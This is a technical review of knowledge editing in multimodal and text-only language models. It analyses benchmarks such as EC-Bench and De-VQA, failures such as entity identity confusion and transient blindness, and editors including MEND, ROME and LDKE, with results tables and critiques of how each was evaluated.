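Suppose an edit makes a model identify a still from the film *The Full Monty* as *Hustle & Flow*. The edit concerns only what the picture shows, so text-only questions about either film should get the same answers as before. But Wu and colleagues found that edited models often answered text-only questions of the form "What is the title of the movie *The Full Monty*?" with the new name, here *Hustle & Flow*. They call this failure Entity Identity Confusion.

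EC-Bench, built from 1,545 edits in VLKEB, tests whether an edit removes the link between the picture and the old film, creates a link between the picture and the new film, and avoids creating a link between the two films.

| Link | Score | Test question | Answer that counts | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Full Monty* to *Hustle & Flow* | Entity Identity Confusion | Text only: "What is the title of the movie *The Full Monty*?" | *Hustle & Flow* | Low |
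| Picture to *The Full Monty* | Old Binding Persistence | With the picture: is the film about (A) unemployed steelworkers or (B) aspiring rappers? | A | Low |
| Picture to *Hustle & Flow* | New Binding Generalization | With the picture: which company distributed the film? | Paramount Vantage | High |

The second test asks about the plot because a question about the title could hide that the model still recognises the original film. If the model recognised *The Full Monty* but had learned to call it *Hustle & Flow*, it would give the new name when asked for the title.

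The table below gives the results for LLaVA. KE is an older editor that, like MEND, trains an auxiliary network to turn gradients into weight changes.

| Editor | Edit succeeds | Confusion | Old link | New link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 26.1% | 92.2% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning (last layer) | 99.4% | 99.1% | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| MEND | 99.0% | 97.2% | 92.1% | 38.8% |
| KE | 99.2% | 96.1% | 92.7% | 38.1% |
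| SERAC | 99.6% | 75.4% | 92.2% | 48.1% |
| IKE | 100.0% | 66.9% | 45.4% | 63.2% |

Fine-tuning and MEND succeeded on almost every edit but also caused almost complete confusion. With MEND, the score for the old link barely changed, from 92.2 per cent before editing to 92.1 per cent after, and the score for the new link fell slightly. Confusion also rose on the study's three other models, though not always as far. On Qwen-VL, for example, it rose from 24.7 per cent to 68.8 per cent with MEND and to 88.2 per cent with fine-tuning.

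IKE came closest to properly changing the label. It halved the old link's score and raised the new link's score by 23 percentage points, probably because it writes the new name into the prompt, where the model can use it to recall other facts. Even so, its confusion score was 66.9 per cent.

### Why an unedited model scores 26 per cent

The confusion score is 26.1 per cent even before editing, when there is no reason to expect a model to misname *The Full Monty* as *Hustle & Flow*. This is because EC-Bench counts the share of correct tokens under teacher forcing. An unedited model can often complete the new name once it has received the start. It can also get tokens right when the old and new names share words. One edit relabels County Tipperary as County Waterford, so a model that still answers "County Tipperary" gets the word "County" right.

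So the baseline doesn't mean that unedited models confuse a quarter of the things they are asked about. A score of 99.1 per cent is still strong evidence of confusion, because it leaves almost no room for partly correct names. IKE's 66.9 per cent is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the model gives the whole new name for about half the edits, or that it gets parts of the name right for many more.

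### Does the model still recognise the old thing?

Wu and colleagues conclude that the edited model recognises the picture as *The Full Monty* and then follows a false link to *Hustle & Flow*. The scores for the old link support the claim about recognition, because if MEND had changed what the model recognises, the answers about steelworkers and rappers should have changed too.

However, the old answer is always option A, so a model that tends to choose A scores well without recognising the film. The score also counts only answers of A, so a model that starts to write "Hustle & Flow" instead of a letter seems to have lost the old link, which may explain some of the lower scores. On MiniGPT-4, KE reduced the score for the old link from 73.0 to 25.7 per cent, while the score for the new link fell from 38.1 to 37.0 per cent. The edit evidently disrupted the old answers without teaching the model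 a new link it could use.

The old link also scores higher than the new one, which Wu and colleagues take as further evidence that the old link is strong. But the scores are hard to compare directly, because one test offers two options and the other requires the model to write out a fact, which it may not know even when it recognises the film. It is safer to compare each score with its own baseline, and for MEND neither score changed much.

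The second half of the conclusion, the false link from one film to the other, depends on the confusion score alone. The question used for that score reuses the wording of the edit. EC-Bench has a language model replace the reference to the image with the old name and leave the rest of the question unchanged, so "Who is the actor featured in this image?" becomes "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" A model that had learned to answer any question beginning "Who is the actor" with the new name would score close to 100 per cent without linking Jack Webb to anyone.

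### Confusion rises with the depth of the edited layer

Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaVA one layer at a time. Confusion stayed near the baseline when they edited the first few layers, rose quickly in the middle layers and approached 100 per cent in the deepest ones. Success on the edited input was high at every layer, though slightly lower at layer 0. The next table compares an early or middle layer, the last layers and the projector. Image locality is measured on visually similar pictures of other things.

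| Edited part of LLaVA | Edit succeeds | Image locality | Confusion | Old link | New link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, layer 5 | 99.5% | 38.7% | 45.1% | 68.8% | 53.4% |
| Fine-tuning, layer 31 | 99.4% | 24.3% | 99.1% | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Fine-tuning, projector | 99.9% | 18.8% | 26.1% | 51.2% | 54.6% |
| MEND, layers 15–17 | 98.6% | 97.2% | 59.7% | 92.6% | 43.9% |
| MEND, layers 29–31 | 99.0% | 86.8% | 97.2% | 92.1% | 38.8% |
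| MEND, projector | 70.7% | 48.1% | 26.1% | 87.6% | 54.3% |

Editing the projector leaves confusion at the baseline of 26.1 per cent, but only because a projector edit can't affect text-only questions. Image locality is a better test of a projector edit. On that test, fine-tuning changed the model's answers for more than 80 per cent of similar pictures, so it seems to have relabelled many pictures besides the one in the edit.

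Fine-tuning layer 5 reduced confusion by more than half, but text generality fell from 99.1 to 92.9 per cent. The score for the new link reached 53.4 per cent, only 13 points above the unedited model. Editing the middle layers with MEND gave the best image locality in the table, but left the old link intact and added less than four points to the new one. On MiniGPT-4, moving fine-tuning from layer 31 to layer 10 lowered confusion from 69.7 to 42.3 per cent, but part of that improvement came from failed edits, because success also fell from 100 to 82.2 per cent.

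To explain the curve, Wu and colleagues say that a model identifies what a picture shows before it recalls facts, so only an early edit would change the link between the picture and the thing it shows. They place this identification in the shallow layers and cite Venhoff and colleagues in support. But Venhoff and colleagues could read a pictured thing's identity in LLaVA only from the middle-to-late layers. Layer 5 comes well before those, so an edit there probably changes how the model processes visual features that many pictures share. That would fit the edit's image locality of 38.7 per cent.

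The curve also has a simpler explanation. As with TMKE's edits, a change to the last layer may make the new answer more likely for any question of the same form. It would then affect both "What is the title of the movie in this scene?" and "What is the title of the movie *The Full Monty*?", even if the model doesn't link the film in the scene to the named one. In an early layer, the backbone still represents the picture and the film's name very differently, so a change made for one has less effect on the other.

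### Transient blindness

Han and colleagues use the term "transient blindness" for models that ignore the picture when a question resembles the edited one. Despite the name, they don't test whether the problem fades with time.

Their test framework, De-VQA, builds new inputs by mixing questions and pictures. For the earlier edit, which makes a model say that a boy's shoes are black, De-VQA starts with the edited question and picture and adds three examples: a similar question with its own picture, an unrelated question with its own picture, and an unrelated question with no picture. It finds the similar example by comparing questions, and skips any with the same answer as the edit. Combining the four texts with the four image inputs gives 16 cells.

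| Question | Edited picture | Similar example's picture | Unrelated picture | No picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of his shoes (edited) | The edit itself | Consistent-image | Random-image | No-image |
| Colour of his hat (similar) | Consistent-image | Consistent-image | Not tested | No-image |
| Position of the door (unrelated) | Random-image | Not tested | Ordinary image locality | Not tested |
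| A character in *Friends* (unrelated) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Ordinary text locality |

Earlier benchmarks used only the two cells for ordinary locality, where both the question and the image input are unrelated to the edit. De-VQA adds seven cells and groups them into three locality scores. Random-image locality covers mismatched questions and pictures, no-image locality covers questions without a picture, and consistent-image locality covers combinations of the edited example and the similar one. In all seven, Han and colleagues count any answer other than the new one ("black") as a success, even if it is wrong.

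They define the three scores as averages over their cells, but their main comparison of editors uses only one cell per score. The individual cells are more informative. The next table gives results for MiniGPT-4 on MMEdit's questions. LiveEdit stores edits in small added modules and selects among them for each input, while T-Patcher adds a few neurons to the last feed-forward layer. The final column shows MEND with the loss that Han and colleagues propose.

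| Test | MEND | LiveEdit | T-Patcher | MEND with added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited question, similar example's picture | 1.0% | 11.6% | 43.0% | 52.0% |
| Edited question, unrelated picture | 3.0% | 0.5% | 54.1% | 62.0% |
| Edited question, no picture | 8.5% | 0.0% | 43.1% | 76.0% |
| Similar question, edited picture | 2.5% | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
| Similar question, its own picture | 82.8% | 11.6% | 63.0% | 81.4% |
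| Similar question, no picture | 23.0% | 0.0% | 38.2% | 88.0% |
| Ordinary image locality | 88.7% | 74.5% | 75.7% | 69.0% |

MEND kept 88.7 per cent of its answers to ordinary image questions. But when the edited question came with an unrelated picture, it avoided the new answer only 3.0 per cent of the time, and only 8.5 per cent of the time when there was no picture. LiveEdit did even worse on both tests. MEND did much better when the question and the picture both came from a similar example. Its edits seem to depend heavily on the exact question, whereas LiveEdit's also spread to similar questions.

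T-Patcher's higher scores are less impressive than they look, because only 19.8 per cent of its edits worked on this model and dataset, and a failed edit rarely produces the new answer anywhere. The scoring also has a problem, because T-Patcher apparently gave the new answer to 37 to 62 per cent of these test inputs, far more often than for the edits themselves. HICE, the editor from *ComprehendEdit*, scored exactly 49.4 per cent on all seven new cells for both models, which Han and colleagues attribute to a classifier whose predictions stay close to 0.5. Comparing cells for a single editor is therefore safer than ranking the editors.

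### Which cells lie outside the edit's scope?

A locality test is fair only if the edit's new answer would be wrong for the test question. The clearest case in De-VQA pairs the similar question with its own picture, because the framework has checked that the correct answer differs from the edit's. An unrelated question about the edited picture is also outside the edit's scope, since an edit about the colour of the boy's shoes shouldn't affect an answer about a door.

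The cell that pairs the similar question with the edited picture is less reliable, because the retrieved question could be a rewording of the edited one. If the question asks about the boy's hat, "black" is outside the edit's scope. But *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* gives the example of "What color are the shoes of this boy?", which belongs to a picture of yellow shoes. If De-VQA pairs that question with the edited picture, "black" is the correct answer, and the test penalises the text generality an edit should have. MEND's 2.5 per cent in this cell could therefore reflect good generality as well as blindness.

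Pairing the edited question with another picture has a smaller problem. The boy in that picture may also be wearing black shoes, which would make the new answer correct, and De-VQA checks the answer only for that picture's own question. If an unrelated picture shows no boy, the question has no correct answer, but the new answer is still unjustified, as it is when there is no picture. These tests detect a model that ignores the picture, but they don't measure how often it would make mistakes on sensible questions.

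VLKEB is a fairer test because its questions are about what a picture shows, so a question such as "Who is the actor featured in this image?" has a different answer for nearly every picture. In Han and colleagues' tests on VLKEB, models edited with MEND rarely gave anything but the new name for unrelated pictures. MiniGPT-4 did so only 5.4 per cent of the time, and BLIP-2 only 12.9 per cent.

This is a reason to doubt that MEND's high image locality on VLKEB means its edits depend on what the picture shows. VLKEB's locality questions often differ from the edit question in both their wording and the type of thing they ask about. In one EC-Bench example, the edit is about an actor and the locality question is about an educational institution. When the question stays the same and only the picture changes, MEND's edits seem to depend very little on the picture.

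### Evidence from token attribution

To find out why the picture loses its influence, Han and colleagues traced which tokens contributed most to the answer. They began with the hidden state of the last token in the final layer and worked backwards. At each step they scored the attention output a against the hidden state h:

D(h, a) = ‖h − a‖ / (‖h − h′‖ + ‖h − m‖ + ‖h − a‖) + cos(h, a)

Here h′ is the hidden state from the layer below and m is the feed-forward output. If the score was high enough, they took the tokens that received the most attention, added them to a list, and repeated the procedure for them. They then divided the total score of the image tokens on the list by that of the text tokens.

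After MEND's edits, the image tokens' share fell sharply in the layers beyond 29, which include the ones MEND changed. Below layer 20, the share was almost the same as in the unedited model. With the added loss, it stayed close to its original level.

The score is hard to interpret because its first term rises as the attention output moves further from the hidden state, while its second rises as the two point in more similar directions. To check the method, Han and colleagues masked every token it had not selected. Masking these tokens only in the top four layers let the models keep between 87 and 95 per cent of their performance. Extending the mask down to layer 25 left BLIP-2 with 56 per cent on MMEdit's questions, and masking all layers left it with 0.2 per cent. But by the top four layers the last token probably already holds most of the information needed, so masking randomly chosen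 tokens there might do little harm either. A comparison with random tokens would show whether the selected ones matter more than others.

A second measurement uses KL divergence to compare how much editing changed the model's output distributions at image tokens and at text tokens. For BLIP-2 on inputs similar to the edit, the change at image tokens was only 2.5 per cent as large as the change at text tokens after MEND's edits, and 37 per cent as large with the added loss. For unrelated image questions, the figures were 48 and 51 per cent.

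These results show that MEND's edits act mostly on text tokens. The effect of an edit could still, in principle, depend on what the picture shows, because by the last layers the question's tokens have already received information from the image through attention. The experiments that swap pictures are better evidence that the effect usually doesn't depend on the picture.

### Training an editor to keep using the picture

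The remedy that Han and colleagues propose changes how MEND's auxiliary networks are trained. To its existing losses for making the edit (L_edit) and preserving unrelated answers (L_loc), they add a third:

L = 0.1 L_edit + L_loc + L_added

L_added = Σₓ KL(P(· | x) ‖ P′(· | x))

where P and P′ are the model's output probabilities before and after the edit. The sum covers three inputs x: the edited question with an unrelated picture, the edited question without a picture, and the similar question with its own picture. The loss penalises the auxiliary networks whenever an edit changes the output on any of these.

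Han and colleagues report that this improves locality by 17 per cent on average. That figure matches the average gain over MEND in percentage points, across two models each tested on two datasets, when the score for each model and dataset is the mean of nine cells. The gain on MMEdit's questions was 30 points for MiniGPT-4 and 19 for BLIP-2, but on VLKEB it was only 7 and 11.

Three of the nine cells use the same kinds of input as the added loss, so some improvement there is expected. Gains in the other cells are better evidence that the method generalises. On MMEdit's questions with MiniGPT-4, the score for the edited question paired with the similar example's picture rose from 1.0 to 52.0 per cent. On VLKEB, the score for the same test rose only from 27.1 to 35.8 per cent, so the model still gave the new name for most of these pictures.

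On MiniGPT-4, edit success on MMEdit's questions barely changed, falling from 99.7 to 99.4 per cent, but ordinary image locality fell from 88.7 to 69.0 per cent in the cell-by-cell results. The Qwen-VL results are averaged over edits to different parts of the model. Random-image locality rose from 19.5 to 50.5 per cent and consistent-image locality from 9.9 to 51.5 per cent, while success on the edited input and its variants fell from 94.7 to 90.8 per cent.

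Some of the figures are uncertain. For the edited question with an unrelated picture on VLKEB, MiniGPT-4 with the added loss is reported to score 32, 42 and 62 per cent in different places. Any of these would be a large improvement over MEND's 5.4 per cent. A summary of the results also puts the model's ordinary image locality on MMEdit's questions at 89 per cent instead of 69, which would mean no drop in locality.

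### One shortcut or two?

Confusion and blindness could have the same cause. If an edit ties the new answer to the wording of the question, the model will answer "Hustle & Flow" both when the edited question comes with another picture and when the question names the old film, *The Full Monty*. If confusion is a separate problem, the new name should appear only when the question mentions *The Full Monty*. Asking "What is the title of the movie *The Ladykillers*?" after the same edit would distinguish the two explanations, but EC-Bench doesn't include this control.

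EVOKE, a text-only benchmark, has a control of this kind. In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) edited facts, for example changing the founder of Microsoft from Bill Gates to Steve Jobs. They then asked about the same subject with a different relation ("When was Microsoft founded?") and about a different subject with the same relation ("Who is the founder of Amazon?"). The table gives the average probability of the new answer in GPT-J, which should be close to zero for both kinds of question.

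| Editor | Same subject, different relation | Different subject, same relation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 37.5% | 56.5% |
| MEND | 12.1% | 13.3% |
| ROME | 54.2% | 2.5% |

ROME's edits depend mainly on the subject's name, as expected, since ROME takes its key from that name. Fine-tuning ties the answer to both the subject and the relation, but more strongly to the relation. MEND's figures are less meaningful because many of its edits failed on reworded questions. Overfitting to a name and overfitting to the rest of the question are therefore different failures, and an editor can cause one with very little of the other.

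In multimodal models, the evidence on late-layer edits suggests that wording is the main cause. MEND's confusion score on MiniGPT-4 was 94.2 per cent in EC-Bench. In De-VQA's tests on the same model and the benchmark EC-Bench draws on, MEND gave the new answer for about 95 per cent of unrelated pictures when the question stayed the same. The two scores count answers differently, so the close match is partly luck. But a model that gives the new name for nearly any picture after an edit could also give it for a text question with the same wording, even without a special link between two films. TMKE's low stability scores after image edits also fit this explanation.

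One result on VLKEB seems to contradict the idea that the question's wording is enough to bring out the new answer. After MEND edits, MiniGPT-4 never gave the new name when asked the edited question without a picture, and BLIP-2 almost never did. However, MiniGPT-4 gave the new name for 72 per cent of merely similar questions without a picture, and it's hard to see why an edit would affect similar questions but not the edited one. On MMEdit's questions, both models edited with MEND gave the new answer without a picture over 90 per cent of the time. The VLKEB result may therefore come from an error in the test, but if it's correct, the old name in EC-Bench's question matters after all.

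Editing late layers can't be the whole cause, because SERAC and IKE also produce confusion without changing the model's weights. A question that repeats the edit's wording is likely to trigger SERAC's stored edit, and with IKE the model may copy the new name from the prompt. Confusion can therefore come from different mechanisms, and moving the edit to an earlier layer would help with only some of them.

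Moving the edit to another part of the model also changes which shortcut the model learns. When Han and colleagues used MEND on the image side of MiniGPT-4, the score for the edited question with an unrelated picture rose from 3.0 to 94.5 per cent. But the score for an unrelated question about the edited picture fell from 84.0 to 20.1 per cent. The model had tied the new answer to the picture and often gave it regardless of the question. This is consistent with EC-Bench, where edits to the projector avoid confusion in text but damage answers about pictures.

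Tests on text-only models suggest that an edit may use little of the question. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine editors that, like ROME, change the model's state at the subject's name. One edit changes the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. On Llama-3-8B and facts from COUNTERFACT, 96 to 98 per cent of edits worked, but the models also gave the new answer to 67 to 77 per cent of negated prompts, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". When the edits were made with negated sentences instead, the models gave the new answer to 76 to 86 per cent of positive prompts. "English" may be a natural way to complete the negated sentence even without an edit, and on another dataset the models gave the new answer to only 4 to 8 per cent of negated prompts. The results for edits made with negated sentences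 are harder to dismiss, because the models learned the opposite of what the sentences meant.

An edit can also depend on the wrong part of the picture. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, describe edits that give the right answer on the original image but remain sensitive to incidental context. They test this by changing backgrounds in a dataset called WATERBIRD-EDIT. Whereas transient blindness makes an edit apply to too many pictures, dependence on the background could make it fail when the same subject appears in a new setting. An image generality test would miss this failure if the second photograph had a similar background to the first.

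## Why does one change spread to some inputs and not to others?

Some edits spread too little and others too far. Li, Zhang and colleagues counted both kinds in LLaVA-1.5 in *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* (2026). Of the edits that succeeded on their own input, 62.2 per cent also held for rewordings and other images without disturbing unrelated answers. Another 28.6 per cent failed on inputs they should have covered, 7.2 per cent changed answers they should have left alone, and 2.0 per cent did both. These proportions depend on the cut-offs, which were a score of at least 0.8 for generality and 0.95 for locality.

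Changing a single layer's weight matrix affects each input according to how similar its vector is to the edited input's vector. This similarity often doesn't match the edit's intended scope, so the same change can miss inputs it should affect and alter others it shouldn't.

### The smallest change to one layer

Suppose the edited input reaches a weight matrix W as the vector k. The matrix outputs Wk, and the edit should make it output v\* instead. The change to the matrix, D, must then satisfy Dk = r, where r = v\* − Wk is the difference between the desired and current outputs.

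Many matrices satisfy this, and the smallest one (by the sum of its squared entries) can be found row by row. The product of row dᵢ with k has to equal rᵢ. Any part of the row at right angles to k makes the row longer without changing that product, so the shortest possible row points along k and equals rᵢk/(k · k). Stacking the rows gives

D = (v\* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

For another input with vector k′, the output changes by

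Dk′ = [(k · k′) / (k · k)] (v\* − Wk)

Every input therefore receives the same correction, scaled by the factor in square brackets. If k and k′ have equal lengths, this factor is their cosine similarity. An input at 60 degrees to the edited one receives half the correction, and an input at right angles receives none. Fine-tuning follows a similar rule because a training step on one token also changes a weight matrix by the product of two vectors, one of which is the token's input to that matrix.

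ROME chooses the change that least disturbs the pairs the layer already stores, rather than the smallest change. This puts C⁻¹ between the two vectors, as in the share s(k) given earlier. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) shows that the result is the same formula applied after whitening, which rescales the keys so that they vary equally in every direction.

Whitening can make a large difference. Suppose C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so typical keys are ten times as large in one direction as in the other. The keys (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so the smallest change that corrects the output for one key would pass on 98 per cent of the correction to the other. Whitening turns the keys into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, so ROME would pass on none of it. However, ROME estimates C from Wikipedia text, so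 whitening may not reduce the weight of directions shared by inputs with pictures.

In practice, whitening doesn't remove all the overlap. Hu and colleagues found some in every layer of the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama models they tested. Most pairs of facts had overlap close to zero, a few had much more, and bigger models had less overall.

These formulas only illustrate what happens in a whole network. Later layers can amplify a small change or cancel a large one, and many editors change several layers at once.

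### A worked example with measured similarities

In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how similar BLIP-2's hidden states are for different questions, at the last token of the prompt. The table uses their average similarities as the share of a correction that each question receives. It assumes the edit adds 6 points to the new answer's score on the edited input, and that the previous answer was 4 points ahead of the new one on every other question.

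| Test question | Similarity to the edited question | Points added to the new answer | Does the model give the new answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 94.7% | 5.7 | Yes |
| Related question, same image | 75.4% | 4.5 | Yes |
| Unrelated question, same image | 67.7% | 4.1 | Yes |
| Unrelated question, no image | 17.3% | 1.0 | No |

A slightly weaker edit, adding 5.6 points, would separate the related question from the unrelated one only if every question had exactly the average similarity for its group. The related question would then gain 4.2 points and the unrelated one 3.8. Gu and colleagues report no figures for the spread of similarity within each group, but if both groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the best cut-off, halfway between the averages, would misplace 35 per cent of each group. A cut-off low enough to include 90 per cent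 of the related questions would also let in about 70 per cent of the unrelated ones. No threshold separates the two groups cleanly unless the spread is very small.

Under the same formula, an edit made with an image can also fail to carry over to text. Suppose an edit uses a photograph of *The French Lieutenant's Woman* to change the model's answer about who wrote the book, and someone then asks the same thing using only the title. If this question has a similarity of 20 per cent to the edited one, the new answer gains 1.2 points and the model's answer is still John Fowles. But a question about the colour of the cover in the photograph could receive about two-thirds of the correction meant for the author question.

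The 20 per cent figure is hypothetical, but a low value is plausible because the questions that averaged 17.3 per cent similarity were also text-only. Those questions were on a different topic from the edit, so the measurement doesn't show how much of the low similarity comes from the missing picture. The measured hidden states are not the vectors that enter the edited weight matrix, and their lengths may differ.

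### Does similarity predict the spread in a whole model?

A similar formula holds approximately for all the weights together. If an edit takes a small step along the gradient for one fact, the probability of another answer changes roughly in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the cosine similarity of these gradients, called GradSim. The researchers tested it on text-only models edited with ROME and MEMIT, using questions whose answers the edit should change. For example, if an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the model should also give his main language as Arabic. The correlation between GradSim and success on such questions reached 0.85.

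Their experiment with two languages closely parallels editing with a photograph and testing with a title. In Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English, edits made in one language usually failed in the other, and gradient similarity between the languages was mostly near zero. But a fact and its negation had very similar gradients, which may explain why edits so often wrongly carry over to negated prompts.

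GradSim showed no significant correlation on questions whose answers should stay the same, so it predicts unintended changes poorly. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) predicted them better using the cosine similarity of hidden states at a single layer. They took 1,000 pairs, each with one fact to edit and one to leave alone, and applied five editors to three text-only models. The similarity before the edit had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.92 with how far the edit shifted the model's output for the other fact, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim.

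Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of effects, which probably raised these correlations above what random pairs would give. But they measured similarity before editing, so the edit can't have caused the similarity, as it might have caused the neuron overlaps in TMKE. Their result also shows that feature entanglement isn't limited to models that process images.

### Editing one thing in a crowded picture

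Most multimodal benchmarks treat a picture as showing one thing, so their locality tests use other pictures. In *Visual-Oriented Fine-Grained Knowledge Editing for MultiModal Large Language Models*, Zeng, Gu and colleagues (2024) introduced FGVEdit to test edits on pictures that show several things. One edit makes the model say that a fire hydrant is red. The model should then answer yes when asked whether the hydrant is the same colour as Christmas, but its answer about how many colours a nearby cone has should not change.

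The researchers built 11,112 examples from VQAv2, a large collection of questions about photographs. They used the first question for each image as the edit. They then used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether changing that answer would affect the answers to the other questions, once with the image and once from the text alone. Where possible, they kept questions that text alone could not settle. The benchmark's specificity score is the average of the share of related questions answered correctly and the share of unrelated questions whose answers didn't change.

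The related questions are not always good tests of an edit. In one example, the edit makes the model say that a man is wearing a necktie, and the related question is how many dots the tie has. The answer, 50, doesn't follow from the edit, so a model can fail this test because it is bad at counting. Zeng and colleagues also give no specificity score for the unedited model, which may already answer many of the related questions correctly.

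The MSCKE editor replaces SERAC's text-only scope classifier with one based on CLIP, which uses both the picture and the question. This raised specificity from 31.9 to 61.6 per cent on BLIP-2 and from 37.9 to 57.2 per cent on MiniGPT-4. MEND, which has no scope classifier, scored higher on both models, with 65.9 and 67.4 per cent. Adding the new classifier to MEND raised its scores to 68.4 and 72.0 per cent.

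The improvement is much larger when the test uses a different picture. The supplement to the conference version, *Visual-Oriented Fine-Grained Knowledge Editing for MultiModal Large Language Models* (2025), reports that SERAC kept only 2.9 per cent of BLIP-2's answers to unrelated image questions on MMEdit, compared with 98.1 per cent for MSCKE. Yet on FGVEdit, the classifier classified only about 65 per cent of inputs correctly. It easily detects that a new picture shows something else, but is much less reliable at identifying which questions about the same picture the edit should affect.

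### LDKE's two diagnoses

Gu and colleagues attribute these failures to two problems. The first is feature entanglement, which makes the edit affect unrelated facts with similar hidden states. The second is what they call causal misalignment: editing methods change layers that help produce the answer instead of the layers the model uses to recall the fact. The edit then works for the original question but not for others that depend on the same fact.

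The choice of layer could matter because, in the one-layer formula, every input receives a correction in the same direction. Near the output, that direction mainly makes the word "red" more probable, which doesn't help when the answer to a question about the hydrant is "yes". A change in an earlier layer could alter how the model represents the hydrant, and later layers could then use that representation to produce different answers.

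LDKE, their editor, chooses the layers separately for each edit. It converts the hidden state at the last prompt token into word probabilities before and after every feed-forward layer, and gives layer l the score

cₗ = log P_after(y) − log P_before(y)

where y is the new answer. It edits the highest-scoring layers in the second half of the model, using auxiliary networks like MEND's. On BLIP-2, choosing layers took about 5 milliseconds per edit, compared with about six and a half minutes for causal tracing. But the score measures how strongly a layer directly promotes the new answer, which the unedited model doesn't normally give. A high score is therefore not evidence that the layer stores the old fact.

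In a comparison without the classifier described below, a model answered 70.9 per cent of FGVEdit's related questions correctly after its last three layers were edited. The score rose to 75.0 per cent when the layers were chosen by causal tracing, and to 76.3 per cent with LDKE's faster method. Gu and colleagues label the model as Gemma3, but the figures for the last three layers are identical to MEND's results on InternVL3.5, so they probably come from that model. These results give some support to causal misalignment, but a gain of about five points suggests that the choice of layer explains only part of the problem.

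### How well the classifier separates related from unrelated questions

LDKE addresses feature entanglement with the Disentanglement Classifier, a small trained network that maps hidden states into a new space and compares each input with the edit there. If their similarity is at least 0.5, the model uses the edited weights. Otherwise, it uses the original ones. During training, one part of the loss pulls related questions towards the edit and pushes unrelated questions about the same image away from it.

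This greatly widened the gap between related and unrelated questions in BLIP-2. The average similarity of related questions fell slightly, from 75.4 to 69.7 per cent, while that of unrelated questions about the same image fell from 67.7 to 30.0 per cent. The classifier only decides which weights to use, so the model's own hidden states remain as entangled as before.

The next table gives results on FGVEdit. "Related" is the share of related questions answered correctly, and "unrelated" is the share of other questions about the same image whose answers didn't change.

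| Editor | BLIP-2, related | BLIP-2, unrelated | Gemma3, related | Gemma3, unrelated | InternVL3.5, related | InternVL3.5, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (backbone) | 12.6% | 35.9% | 28.0% | 23.4% | 26.0% | 17.6% |
| IKE | 16.0% | 24.2% | 20.2% | 30.7% | 22.5% | 23.2% |
| MEND | 59.0% | 71.6% | 47.0% | 62.8% | 70.9% | 19.8% |
| MSCKE | 53.7% | 69.5% | 51.0% | 16.3% | 69.0% | 12.1% |
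| LDKE | 61.1% | 86.2% | 53.2% | 65.2% | 73.3% | 23.5% |

Fine-tuning the backbone succeeded on 100 per cent of the edited questions in all three models, so its low scores here clearly show overfitting. LDKE has the best score in every column, but its lead on unrelated questions is large only on BLIP-2. On the other two models it beats MEND by less than four points.

The scores for unrelated questions also put a lower limit on the classifier's errors. The answer to an unrelated question can change only if the classifier wrongly sends the question to the edited weights. This happened for at least 14 per cent of unrelated questions on BLIP-2, 35 per cent on Gemma3 and 76 per cent on InternVL3.5. The wide gap in similarity that Gu and colleagues measured on BLIP-2 evidently doesn't carry over to InternVL3.5.

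On VLKEB, where the locality test shows a different picture, LDKE left over 99 per cent of answers unchanged on both Gemma3 and InternVL3.5. Its portability was 45.2 per cent on Gemma3 and 18.6 per cent on InternVL3.5, compared with 37.7 and 9.1 per cent for MEND. As with MSCKE, recognising a different picture is much easier than telling apart two questions about the same one.

### Why LDKE collapses after ten edits

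These results come from single edits. When Gu and colleagues made ten edits in a row, LDKE's reliability, generality and portability fell to nearly zero, while LiveEdit remained stable through 100 edits. They blame LDKE's auxiliary networks, which learned to produce weight changes for the original model. Each edit moves the model further from the one the networks were trained on, so the weight changes they produce suit it less well.

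Interference between edits could also contribute. In the single-layer formula, a share of every later correction is added to each stored fact, and these shares accumulate. Hu and colleagues argue that this is the fundamental reason long series of edits fail. They expect the damage to grow in proportion to the number of edits, but the overlaps they measured average about zero, so some of the errors should cancel out. They report that models edited with ROME or MEMIT degrade severely after dozens or hundreds of edits. LDKE's failure after only ten edits suggests that its auxiliary networks are the more immediate problem.

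### Overfitting in text-only models

Text-only editing has much the same problem. In EVOKE, Zhang and colleagues also used questions that require a further step of reasoning. For example, after the edit that names Steve Jobs as Microsoft's founder, the model may answer "Steve Jobs" when asked which college the founder attended. On GPT-J, ROME raised the average probability of the edit's answer on such questions from 0.3 to 41.0 per cent. The probability of the correct answer also rose, from 5.2 to 18.0 per cent, so the model could make some use of the new fact, but the edit's answer was usually more probable.

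Zhang and colleagues attribute this overfitting to training that directly ties one prompt to one answer. With ROME, the position of the edit makes the problem worse. Meng and colleagues take the key at the last token of the subject's name, and the hidden state there can't depend on later words in a language model that reads from left to right. "Microsoft was founded by" and "Microsoft has its headquarters in" therefore produce the same key. Both prompts receive the full correction at the edited layer, and only later layers can distinguish the two facts. ROME includes a penalty meant to preserve the model's general description of the subject, but it applies only to a prompt of the form "Microsoft is a".

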